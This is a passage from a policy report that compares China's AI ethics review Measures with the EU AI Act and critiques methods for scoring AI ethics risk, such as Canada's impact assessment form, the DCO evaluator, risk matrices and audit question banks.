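Article 6 is in the chapter on services and promotion, separate from the procedures that bind applicants. It does not require developers to use an audit tool or committees to ask for a scenario. The Measures also do not define "application scenario" or explain how to write one, test a system in it, or decide when the result is bad enough to refuse a project. The wording does not overstate what is known, since research on scenarios is at an early stage everywhere.

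The application form comes closest to describing a scenario, since developers must list the expected fields of application and groups of users. The worksheet from NIST and Carnegie Mellon also covers indirect users. A developer could complete the Chinese form for a résumé ranker by writing "recruitment" and "human resources staff" without mentioning job applicants. The committee would have to address the effects on them through its own questions about fairness.

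China's cybersecurity standards committee has drafted a more detailed method for sorting AI by security risk. 网安标委's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), released in draft in January, has organisations place each application in one of five risk levels, based on the security features of its scenario and the system's level of intelligence. Everyone who builds or runs the system must then have a security capability rating at least as high as that level. For effects on ethics, the draft refers readers to a separate guide from 2021. An ethics version of the scale would need a way to rank insults to someone's dignity, which is much harder than ranking data leaks.

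### Misuse disappears from the final text

In August 2025 the Chinese government published a draft for comment, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The draft required the developer's risk assessment to cover the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology. The final Measures require it to cover only risks from the technology's 预期应用, or "expected application". The Chinese words for misuse and abuse do not appear in the final text, so the narrower scope does not come from the translation.

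This change weakens assessment by scenario. Suppose an insurer obtains the triage assistant's urgency scores and uses them to set premiums. The draft would have given the committee a reason to ask the developer about that use in advance. Under the final text, the developer can accurately say that its product is for patients. The committee may still raise the matter when it weighs risks against benefits, and the project leader must later report changes in risk, but nobody has to consider the insurer's use at the time of application.

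The official explanation gives no reason for the change. Perhaps developers objected that they could not predict everything a stranger might do with their software. That is true, but the government could have made the duty cover only misuse that a careful developer would foresee.

Other changes strengthened the rules. The final text has six matters for review, up from five in the draft, because privacy now has its own heading. Unlike the draft, it also requires the developer to describe how it will monitor the risks and bars a service centre from re-examining a project that it reviewed.

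### Six months of pilots

In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme to put the Measures into practice. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the ethics risks behind it, so the government is aware of at least the main problems with the résumé ranker and the companion. The pilot covered provinces and other regions with national zones for AI innovation. According to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, each province nominated one or two cities and the programme ran from 1 June to 30 November.

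The cities were to assess real AI projects using existing Chinese guidelines on ethics risk, send organisations without a committee to a local centre, and turn whatever worked into standards. The targets included more than five standards, a database of ethics risk cases, some technical tools and at least three expert reviews. The target for reviews is low. A province could meet it with one project from each group in the annex, which would give the ministry little evidence about the boundaries between the groups.

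The ministry also promised recognition, favourable policies and funding to the regions that performed best. A city may not expect to win these by refusing its own companies' projects.

The pilot's published tasks mainly concern committees, centres, procedures and standards. None of them requires a city to write an application scenario and test a system in it. Zeng Tieyong, a university researcher in mathematical AI interviewed in China Daily, sees the pilot as a move from broad principles to governance of specific scenarios, and that may still turn out to be right.

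Little has come out since. On 26 August the ministry told a press conference that it was organising ethics reviews in several cities (Jiang Huizi 姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). The same month, MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported that a research arm of the ministry was preparing a service centre to review projects and advise companies. Now that the pilot has ended, the cities are due to send the ministry summary reports. As of early December, there seems to be no public account of how many projects they reviewed or whether they rejected any.

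### Whether review becomes a formality

Before the Measures existed, Zhao Jingwu (赵, 2025) of Beihang University's law school argued that AI ethics reviews in China had in practice become empty formalities. His law journal article on the design of these reviews, *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, blames confusion about what a review is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure vague. Ethical norms are also soft, so a committee applying them has little force behind it. Zhao would make review committees compulsory only in sensitive fields, and would have the authorities use the committee's conclusions together with a safety assessment when they decide what to do about a project.

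Similar complaints have continued since the Measures came out. In Zhang Fan's (张, 2026) *AI与伦理*, a newspaper feature on medical AI, the medical ethicist Liu Junrong says ethics committees vary in competence and warns researchers against complying in form only. Liu Yin's (刘, 2026) *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* reports that the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan, speaking at the founding meeting of a national society for technology ethics in late November, said ethical claims are hard to apply because they come with principles but no concrete standards of measurement.

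The ministry acknowledges that companies lack technical means, adequate standards and governance tools, and presents the chapter on services and promotion as the remedy. Small companies are to get extra support.

I think this answer works for part of the problem, because no committee can apply a standard that does not exist, and a small firm may get a better review from a centre's full-time staff than from five busy colleagues.

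Tools do much less about incentives. The company sets up the committee that judges its projects, and the Measures require it to protect the committee's independence but let it decide how. A tool could even make an empty review quicker, since a committee can attach a report showing no problems to a decision it has already made. The share of projects that committees refuse or send back would be a better sign of whether reviews matter. The authorities could calculate that share from the annual reports that committees and centres must submit to a national platform, but the Measures do not require anyone to publish it.

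### Europe's lists

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts systems by "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is, roughly, the developer or the company that sells the system under its own name.

Article 5 bans some practices outright. The original bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover:

- harmful manipulation, and harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation
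- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building face databases by indiscriminate scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

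Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Some bans depend heavily on the setting. For example, software that reads emotions from faces is generally illegal in a classroom but only classed as high-risk in a shop.

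Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are much narrower than the areas. They include judging a person's creditworthiness but not a company's, so a bank's memo on a personal loan may count as high-risk while its memo on a loan to an incorporated bakery does not. Of the two call-centre tools described earlier, the list covers the one that evaluates employees but not the one that spots sales opportunities. The Act therefore often splits a use case where the people at risk change, which is also a good way to divide scenarios.

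Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, polishes work that a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or only prepares material for an assessment. Software that translates résumés could qualify. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document that judgement. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, cannot be exempt, and this rules out software that ranks résumés.

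Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the systems suitably accurate and secure. Their risk management must cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the kind of limited duty that China's final text lacks. Before selling a system, the provider must check that it meets these requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, with no outside body involved. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and AI in a regulated product such as a lift follows the procedure for that product.

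Providers assess most of the high-risk systems on the EU's list themselves. This raises the same concern about independence as the Chinese committees, although regulators can demand the documents later and impose fines. New York's hiring law is stricter on this point because it requires an independent auditor.

The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the rules were due to start, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A ranking tool that private employers are already using by 2 December 2027 generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly.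 Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has also drafted guidelines on what counts as high-risk.

### The companion and the borrowed model

The three uses from the start of the report come out quite differently under the two sets of rules.

| Use | EU AI Act | China's Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of emergency patients | High-risk | Committee review, plus expert re-examination if highly autonomous |
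| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Committee review |
| Companion chatbot | Not listed as such, but some designs may be banned | Committee review, perhaps expert re-examination |

The companion app fits badly into Europe's categories because Annex III has no entry for companionship. If the app infers the user's mood from their voice, it probably counts as emotion recognition and is therefore high-risk, but inferring the same mood from typed messages doesn't count, because text is not biometric data. This distinction has little to do with how dependent the user becomes on the app.

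The ban on manipulation looks more promising, since a guilt appeal at bedtime is plainly meant to change what the user does. But the ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and one late night is unlikely to meet that standard. A regulator would have to show that repeated appeals together cause such harm or are reasonably likely to. The case is easier for the fifteen-year-old, because the Act separately bans harmful exploitation of vulnerability due to age, though it does not list loneliness. If no ban applies, a text-based companion mostly just has to make clear that it is a machine.

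In China, whether a companion chatbot needs re-examination depends on whether it counts as a system that integrates humans and machines. CSET translates the phrase as "human-computer fusion", which suggests brain implants, but the rule's reference to emotions fits a companion chatbot well. Even if it does count, Article 26 might exempt it from re-examination as a generative AI service.

China has also written rules specifically for this use. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (Jia and Long [贾 and 龙], 2026) explains that a draft from December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. Xie and colleagues list the resulting measures among the rules of 2026. Jia and Long cite media reports that extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent. Regulators can add a new use to a list, but they may do so only after people have been hurt.

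The other hard case is an employer who pastes 200 résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. If the chatbot's maker advertises it for recruitment, the maker is the provider of a high-risk system. Otherwise, Article 25 of the EU Act treats a customer who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one as the new provider, so from December 2027 the employer would need technical documents, risk management and a conformity assessment.

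This closes the gap on paper, but it gives the duties to whoever knows least about the model. The original maker must help by providing information unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and a cautious maker will rule them out in its terms.

China's Measures may not require anyone to assess the hiring use. A company that builds a recruitment product on the model is developing technology, so it should apply for review, and the committee should ask about fair access to opportunities. But an employer who only pastes résumés into the model is arguably not doing research or development. The model's maker has to assess the expected application, and if it expected people to draft emails, it has no duty to consider the 190 applicants who were not chosen.

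## How ethics risks are scored

China's rules have ethics committees choose a review procedure based on the likelihood and severity of the risks, and the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two. Neither text explains how to measure or combine them. Governments and researchers elsewhere have tried to do so with questionnaires, points and formulas.

### Likelihood times severity

The EU's definition closely follows one from safety engineering, which Touzet and colleagues cite from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a standard behind many others on the safety of products. In the simplest version, an assessor lists the harmful events a system could cause, gives each one a probability P and a severity s, and adds up the products:

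expected harm = P₁s₁ + P₂s₂ + … + Pₙsₙ

If a system has a 10% chance of causing 50 units of harm and a 50% chance of causing 4, its expected harm is 5 + 2 = 7 units.

The calculation assumes that assessors can list the possible wrongs in advance and that each wrong has a probability. It also assumes that all severities lie on one scale, so that a missed emergency is a definite number of times worse than an insult, and that assessors can rank or add the products of probability and severity without considering who is harmed.

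Few assessors have real probabilities or a real unit of harm, so most rate likelihood and severity in steps, often from 1 to 5, and treat the ratings as numbers. Touzet and colleagues call this semi-quantitative estimation and give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places pandemics and cyberattacks on the same grid.

### Canada's points

Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk:

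| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A project that scores up to 25% of the maximum is at Level I, "little to no impact". Level II goes up to 50%, Level III to 75%, and Level IV covers the rest. The level determines some of the department's legal duties, including the type of peer review and how much humans must be involved in decisions.

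Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that Treasury Board staff set the points for each question by judging how much it matters relative to the others. The results can look odd. Data is worth slightly more than impact, so a system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would get 52 out of 169, or 31%, and count as "moderate". (A real system that harmful would pick up points in other areas too.)

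Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal. Earning at least 80% of these points reduces a department's risk score by 15%. For example, a department with 90 risk points has a score of 53%, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its risk score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, but with 61 it would get no reduction and stay in Level III.

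Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Ignorance can therefore lower a system's score, though not knowing how the system treats people is surely a reason for more concern.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage the recalculation of benefit claims list 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. This low score put the model at Level I, which requires no peer review or public notice.

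Departments score themselves, and a Treasury Board official told Kaye that the quality of the assessments varies. IT departments often handled the early ones without lawyers or experts on the people affected. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, many students did not understand how the form produced its scores or found the scores hard to interpret. One complained that no question made them think about which groups the system could harm most. The current form does cover how well a system performs for people with different personal characteristics.

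The most useful part of the scheme may be that departments must publish the answers. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, learned from a document published with one assessment that travel history and country of origin affected how a government tool sorted applicants, which a score alone would not have shown.

### The Digital Cooperation Organization's evaluator

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is an intergovernmental body whose 16 member states adopted AI principles in February 2025. Its AI Ethics Evaluator is an online questionnaire with one version for developers and another for organisations that deploy AI. According to the DCO's *Responsible and Ethical AI* (2025), users rate the severity and likelihood of risks from 1 to 5 in six categories: accountability, transparency, discrimination, privacy, environmental impact and human welfare. For each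 category, the software multiplies the average severity rating by the average likelihood rating. A score of 2 or less is low risk, above 2 and up to 9 is medium, and above 9 is high. High-risk systems need a full reassessment every six months, medium-risk systems every year and low-risk systems every 18 months.

In one of the guide's examples, a minor problem with human oversight (severity 2) that may occur occasionally (likelihood 3) scores 6. By the same rule, a critical harm (5) that occurs rarely (1) scores only 5.

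Averaging before multiplying makes this worse. Suppose the companion app has two risks in the human welfare category. One is critical and almost certain, so it gets 5 for both severity and likelihood, and the other gets 1 for both. Both averages are 3, so the product is 9 and the category is rated medium. Scored separately, the two risks would get 25 and 1.

The DCO rates each category separately because, according to the guide, excellence in one area cannot compensate for deficiencies in another. This avoids the common mistake of letting a good score in one category, such as privacy, hide a bad one in another, such as discrimination, although the software also reports an overall result.

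The evaluator is a general tool that uses the same questions and analysis for every application domain. Users enter their domain, for example healthcare or human resources, but only for statistical purposes. Details specific to triage or hiring can therefore affect the result only through the user's own ratings.

### Novelli's scenarios and weights

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, took the opposite approach and built the score from the details of a scenario. They wrote while the EU AI Act was still a draft and worried that it tied risk too closely to broad areas of use. Their framework comes from research on climate risk, and their example is software that estimates for a criminal court whether a defendant will reoffend. The assessor begins with four determinants of risk:

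- Hazard: what could go wrong, such as an opaque model or outdated training data.
- Exposure: who and what could suffer, including defendants, equality and the right to a defence.
- Vulnerability: what makes them easier to hurt, such as poverty, or judges who do not understand the software.
- Response: existing safeguards, such as a rule against using postcodes that reveal ethnicity.

The determinants can make each other worse. Biased data does more damage in an opaque model because nobody notices the bias, and even more where the courts already treat a group badly. The assessor uses the hazards and safeguards to judge likelihood, and the hazards, exposure and vulnerability to judge severity. The assessor then uses a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity to place the risk in one of the draft Act's four categories: minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. Novelli and colleagues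 accept that others might reasonably fill in some of the grid's cells differently.

Next comes a proportionality test adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, to check whether the restrictions that go with a category cost more than they protect:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

I is how badly the restrictions interfere with the software's purpose, here public safety. C is how important it is in this case to protect the competing principle, here that courts punish people only for what they are culpable for. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general weights of the two principles. Each of the four variables is set to 1, 2, 4 or 16. Novelli and colleagues treat the restrictions as proportionate if the result is between 1 and 4, too soft if it is below 1, and too strict if it is above 4.

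For the court software, I is set at 16, because a ban would interfere with safety to the maximum degree, and every other variable is set at 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, so the ban just passes. If another assessor sets C one step lower, at 2, the result is 8 and the ban fails.

The formula makes people state their weights, so a defendant's lawyer could challenge a rating of 2 more easily than an unexplained verdict. But the numbers add no evidence. Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can fix binding values for fundamental rights in advance, and that attempts to rank those rights strictly have failed.

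### A score that reverses the order

For example, a hospital might score two risks its triage assistant poses over the coming year. Risk A is that a faulty update makes the assistant miss emergencies for a whole weekend. Risk B is that the assistant sends many patients to hospital unnecessarily. The figures are invented.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 2 (about 5%) | 5 (1,000 units) | 10 | 50 units |
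| Risk B | 4 (about 45%) | 3 (10 units) | 12 | 4.5 units |

Going by the scores, the hospital should deal with the needless trips first, even though the expected harm from the missed emergencies is about eleven times greater. The DCO's bands would not separate the two risks, since both scores are "high". Novelli and colleagues' grid also ranks the needless trips higher, because it counts a moderate harm with a likelihood of 45% as a high risk and a major harm with a likelihood under 20% as a limited one.

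The error arises because the ratings record only an order. A 5 is worse than a 3, but the hospital can't tell from the ratings that it is a hundred times worse. Labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 would be equally valid because they keep the same order, but Risk A would then score 14 and come first. A ranking that changes with the choice of labels is no guide to the harm. Adding the original ratings instead of multiplying them doesn't solve the problem, because both risks then score 7.

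This is a well-known fault of risk matrices, the coloured grids that many organisations use to combine likelihood and severity. Cox's mathematical analysis found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%. They can even do worse than chance when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Risks A and B fit that pattern, as do many ethics risks. For example, a chatbot annoys people daily but very rarely contributes to a death.

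*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which builds on Cox, recommends replacing ordinal scales with ranges of real values and probability distributions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a similar method in a survey of 272 AI experts, who spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic. The written descriptions of the levels covered damage to rights and well-being as well as injury and financial loss. An expert could show that a risk was probably negligible but possibly catastrophic by putting 95 points on the first level and 5 on the last.

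*AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a measure that uses only the order of severity levels, not how far apart they are. Its ranking of harm categories hardly changed when the researchers swapped up to five randomly chosen pairs of levels. That is reassuring if assessors disagree about the order, but it may also mean that severity has little influence on the ranking.

Expected harm can also be a poor guide. If the faulty update had a probability of 0.1%, its expected harm would be 1 unit, less than that of the needless trips, but many people would still want the hospital to rule it out first. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call this a gap in the expected-risk approach. They argue that the Act implies a different approach, in which assessors look at severity first and consider probability only for harms that are severe enough. Touzet and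 colleagues found a comparable practice in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, which all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events.

### Ethical objections to the four premises

Better arithmetic would fix the order of Risks A and B. Other objections would remain even if every number were accurate.

Scoring starts with a list of possible harms. A questionnaire, like the first version of Singapore's Starter Kit, can miss a harm that is not on its list. Honest assessors would include with the score a note of what they did not look for.

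The probability of a harm depends on how the assessor defines the event. Suppose one companion chat in 10,000 causes serious distress. Someone who opens the app three times a day then has roughly a 10% chance of such an episode within a year, if the chats are independent, and among 100,000 such users about 10,000 would have one. A developer could correctly report the first figure and a regulator the last. Gasiola and colleagues therefore recommend estimating probability under several interpretations. They also point out that a company that equates probability with past frequency has an incentive to collect little data, because a harm it has never recorded gets a probability of zero. Even if a company has checked 100 chats and found no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

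Some wrongs hardly involve probability. If an employer decides that rejected applicants may never ask for a reason, none of them will get one. Scoring the likelihood as 5 out of 5 does not help to decide whether that is acceptable.

One objection to a single scale of severity is that some wrongs cause no measurable damage. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a person whose data a company exposes or monitors without consent, and who may lose only control over part of their life. Courts sometimes award compensation for such wrongs. An EU court ordered the European Commission to pay one man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data abroad. But that sum settles what the Commission owes him, and it would be strange to conclude from it that 100 such transfers are exactly as bad as a €40,000 theft.

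The other objection is that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever others would gain. On this view, it is a mistake for an assessor to score a rights violation as one more number, because a large enough benefit could then outweigh it. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi make the related argument that the AI Act's move from a rights-based to a risk-based approach undermines its protection of human rights.

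Gasiola and colleagues think rights and risk scores are compatible. Courts regularly judge how serious an interference with a right is and weigh it against other interests, and the exceptions to the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work reflect the same kind of weighing. So the objection is too strong as a claim about every right, but it is much more convincing for a few, and a scoring scheme can use a veto to protect those few. *MedSkillAudit* (2026), a method for auditing add-on skills for medical research agents, includes veto checks. A skill that fails one falls into the "reject" range however good the rest of its design is.

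Ranking or adding the products raises the question of who bears the risk and who gains. Suppose a change to the triage assistant saves 50,000 patients ten minutes each but makes it more likely to miss strokes in older people who describe their symptoms vaguely. In a total, enough saved minutes can outweigh the missed strokes, even though the older patients don't get those minutes. The same total could come from a change whose harms and benefits fall on the same people, which would be far easier to defend. Novelli and colleagues' assessor would at least record the older patients under vulnerability, but the single severity rating that follows would not show this.

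Scores based on likelihood and severity also leave out consent. An adult who downloads a companion app has accepted some risk, though probably not the risk that the app will try to make them feel guilty. A job applicant can refuse a résumé ranker only by giving up the chance at the job. If the harms to a lonely user and an applicant were equally likely and severe, they would get the same score. Canada's form gives up to 10 mitigation points for consultation, which is useful, but a department can consult people and still do what they objected to.

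### Directing attention or making the decision

Defenders of scoring can reply that most of these criticisms miss the point, because a score is only meant to show people where to look. If a committee has one afternoon to review forty possible wrongs, following a rough ranking may be better than starting with whichever one the most vocal member raises. People then make the decisions, and they can take rights, consent and fairness into account.

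The reply suits the evaluator from the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) fairly well. The DCO describes the evaluator's results as informational, not as a definitive measure of risk. A firm rated "high" for privacy receives advice on privacy, and little is lost if the correct rating was "medium".

It suits Canada's scheme less well, because the level determines legal duties. In the example above, one mitigation point decided whether a department had to meet the Level III requirements or only the Level II ones. Novelli and colleagues also want companies to be able to use their method to argue for a lower legal category. When a score affects legal duties, the people filling in the form have a reason to aim for a particular result. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and warn that it could leave systems in too low a category.

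Scores can also direct attention to the wrong risks. If the hospital followed its scores, it would spend the afternoon on needless trips. If scores are used to set an agenda, a better rule is to include every risk with a severity of 4 or 5, whatever its likelihood, and to list separately the questions that no score can settle, such as who agreed to the risk.

Another option is to grade systems by description instead of points. *Research on ethical risk governance of medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Yu, 2024) describes a 2023 Chinese standardisation guide with five grades, from E0 for systems with no ethics risk to E4 for prohibited ones. A system is E3, or high risk, if it directly affects matters such as product safety, individual rights or market fairness, and E2 if its effect is indirect or only potential. These descriptive grades can't be mistakenly multiplied as points can,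 but they are very coarse. The triage assistant and the résumé ranker would probably both be E3, and a committee would still have to decide which needed more of its time.

### Whether two assessors give the same score

A score that depends mostly on who fills in the form is of little use, even for setting an agenda. This is a real risk because *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), a review of existing frameworks, found that they rely mainly on assessors' subjective answers to questions and checklists. Yet there seems to be no published study in which independent assessors scored the same system with Canada's form, the DCO's evaluator or Novelli and colleagues' method and then compared results.

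The nearest evidence on whether assessors agree comes from security. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 cases. They gave the same rating in 60% of cases and were within one level in 97%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 with partial credit for near misses. The assessors tended to disagree when a document described a safeguard but they could not find a working example to inspect.

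When ratings are multiplied, a difference of one level between assessors can change the risk category. On the DCO's scale, a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 3 give a score of 9, which is medium, while a severity of 4 gives 12, which is high. If two assessors agreed on severity 60% of the time and on likelihood 60% of the time, and agreement on one were independent of agreement on the other, they would agree on both only 36% of the time.

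Clearer rules help raters agree. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people practised on two examples and then rated 25 threats by answering questions from a fixed rubric. The researchers worked out the severity bands from these answers, and the bands matched between pairs of raters 92% of the time. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of annotators gave identical scores in 85% of 390 comparisons, but they were judging how thoroughly developers and others report on social impacts, which is easier to check than how bad the impacts are.

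Evidence is mixed on how easily AI uses can be sorted into legal categories. For *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two of the researchers studied the relevant articles of the EU AI Act, then sorted 138 uses of AI on phones and wearable devices into three risk classes under the Act. A language model sorted the same uses and agreed with the researchers on 85% of them. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), which reports experiments with practitioners, found that the Act's classification scheme is hard to interpret, particularly for people without expertise in the law.

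Ethical severity is probably harder to agree on than any of these. People who rated written scenarios of AI harm for *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) disagreed more about some scenarios than others, and a model trained to predict their average rating did worse where they disagreed more. Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual items. In *MedSkillAudit*, an automated audit and an expert consensus gave 75 skills nearly the same mean score, 71.0 and 72.4, but the audit scored individual skills as much as 43 points below the experts or 29 above them.

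Even if raters agreed, their scores could still be wrong. Five employees of the companion's maker might all give a guilt appeal a severity of 1, while five people who had tried to quit the app might all give it a 4. Each group would agree perfectly. Comparing the two groups would reveal more about the score than comparing colleagues.

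## What general-purpose assessment and audit tools do

Canada's form and the Digital Cooperation Organization's evaluator are two of several hundred tools for judging AI systems. Many of these tools are general-purpose, meaning they use the same questions or tests for different systems and uses.

The simplest way to sort the tools is by what an auditor has at the end.

| Product | Typical tool | What the auditor of a résumé ranker might get |
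|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | A questionnaire or checklist | "Yes, rejected applicants can ask for a review", with a document to support it |
| Test results | Software that runs a model on prepared data | The gap in callback rates between two groups of applicants |
| Records | An incident log, or a register of what affected people worry about | A list of applicants' objections, with the measure each applicant would use |
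| A graded report | A rubric with a fixed set of grades | One grade for the whole system, with advice on how to improve it |

The categories overlap, since an assessor usually needs answers and test results to write a graded report.

### A survey of 390 tools

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed survey of the field, though it is now three years old. It sorts 390 tools, collected between August 2022 and September 2023, into seven stages of an audit. It counts anything that auditors use as a tool, including software, services, written frameworks and databases.

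| Stage | What the tools are for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems worth auditing and harms to look for | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Setting principles, checking practice against them, documenting it | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Giving auditors controlled access to a company's models or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence independently, for instance from websites or volunteers | 42 |
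| Performance analysis | Measuring accuracy and fairness, and explaining a model's outputs | 116 |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Helping people act on the results | 13 |

These numbers come from the paper's text. A table in the same paper has slightly higher ones for most stages, such as 194 for standards and 126 for performance analysis. Each set adds up to more than 390, probably because some tools serve several stages.

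There are far more tools for evaluating a system than for finding out what to evaluate or acting on the result. The standards and performance stages have 300 entries combined, compared with 58 for harms discovery, communication and advocacy. The standards stage includes 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists and similar self-assessments, but only six methods for affected people to help set the standards. The only two communication tools visualize datasets. Ojewale and colleagues found no public registry of audit reports.

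They also interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools, at 24 organisations in North America and Europe. Some found the checklists too vague to tell them where to begin. Others thought the tools concentrated on fairness and neglected issues like privacy. For one government auditor, 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and the survey found no tool for that. Many auditors built their own software, either because nothing available fitted or because colleagues would take an outsider's tool less seriously. A few described problems that no software could fix, including one who had seen a company block the publication of results.

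The survey team searched mainly in English and thinks it probably missed tools from outside the West, so the survey is a poor guide to what Chinese committees could use. The survey also ends before most of the software for testing language models came out.

No later count seems to use the same stages, but newer surveys suggest that the gaps remain. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of the practitioners surveyed said their system affected people who do not use it, yet only 11% had involved such people. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Kuehnert and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the responsible AI tools they reviewed came without even suggestive evidence that they are usable or effective.

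### The Responsible AI Question Bank

A questionnaire is cheap and needs no access to the model. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest, built at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The team extracted 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including Canada's form, merged those that overlapped, and later added questions from the EU AI Act and from ISO/IEC's standard for managing AI. The final bank has 245 questions, grouped under Australia's eight AI ethics principles.

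Each question is assigned to a level and a stage of development. For the résumé ranker, an executive would answer a level 1 question on whether all users can understand the outcome. A product manager would answer a level 2 question on whether the team planned for interpretability from the start, and an engineer would answer a level 3 question on whether the team tried to use the simplest model possible. The links between levels let an assessor check one answer against another and look into conflicts, such as a yes from the executive and a no from the engineer.

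The questions are spread unevenly, with 57 on accountability, 40 of which concern how the company manages AI, and only four on contestability, which is people's ability to challenge a decision. For an applicant who has nobody to ask for the reason behind a decision, those four may matter more than all the rest. Lee and colleagues explain that most earlier frameworks hardly mention contestability, so the question set they built by merging those frameworks has little on it too.

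The main evidence comes from eight early-stage projects at an Australian research organisation in 2023. Assessors chose three to five questions per principle, interviewed each team for 90 minutes, and returned some months later with more detailed questions. The interviews brought up things that people had overlooked. For example, the leader of a drug-discovery project had not considered who would own chemical formulas stored in university repositories. That oversight could lead to a property dispute, but it is only distantly an ethics risk. Across the projects, the biggest weakness was missing documentation of who was responsible for what.

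No team went through the same interviews without the bank, so an experienced interviewer working without it might have found the same gaps, or more. The projects also had few real users yet, so the assessors may have recorded a low risk for contestability only because there were few people to contest anything.

For a second trial, the researchers put 42 of the questions into a framework that investors can use to judge companies, and 28 companies took part in the project. Much of the reported success is interest in the framework, including more than 1,000 downloads of the final report in a week. This shows demand, but not whether the framework gives investors accurate information about companies.

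Users said that the question bank was sometimes too long, that not all questions applied at every stage, and that assessors needed instructions for judging the answers. Lee and colleagues warn that yes/no questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality". Their remedy is to require evidence and attach a measure to each question, but so far they have worked this out only for the investors' version. One of their measures, the number of AI incidents that a company has reported to outsiders, is hard to interpret because a high number could mean that the company's systems are dangerous or that it is unusually honest.

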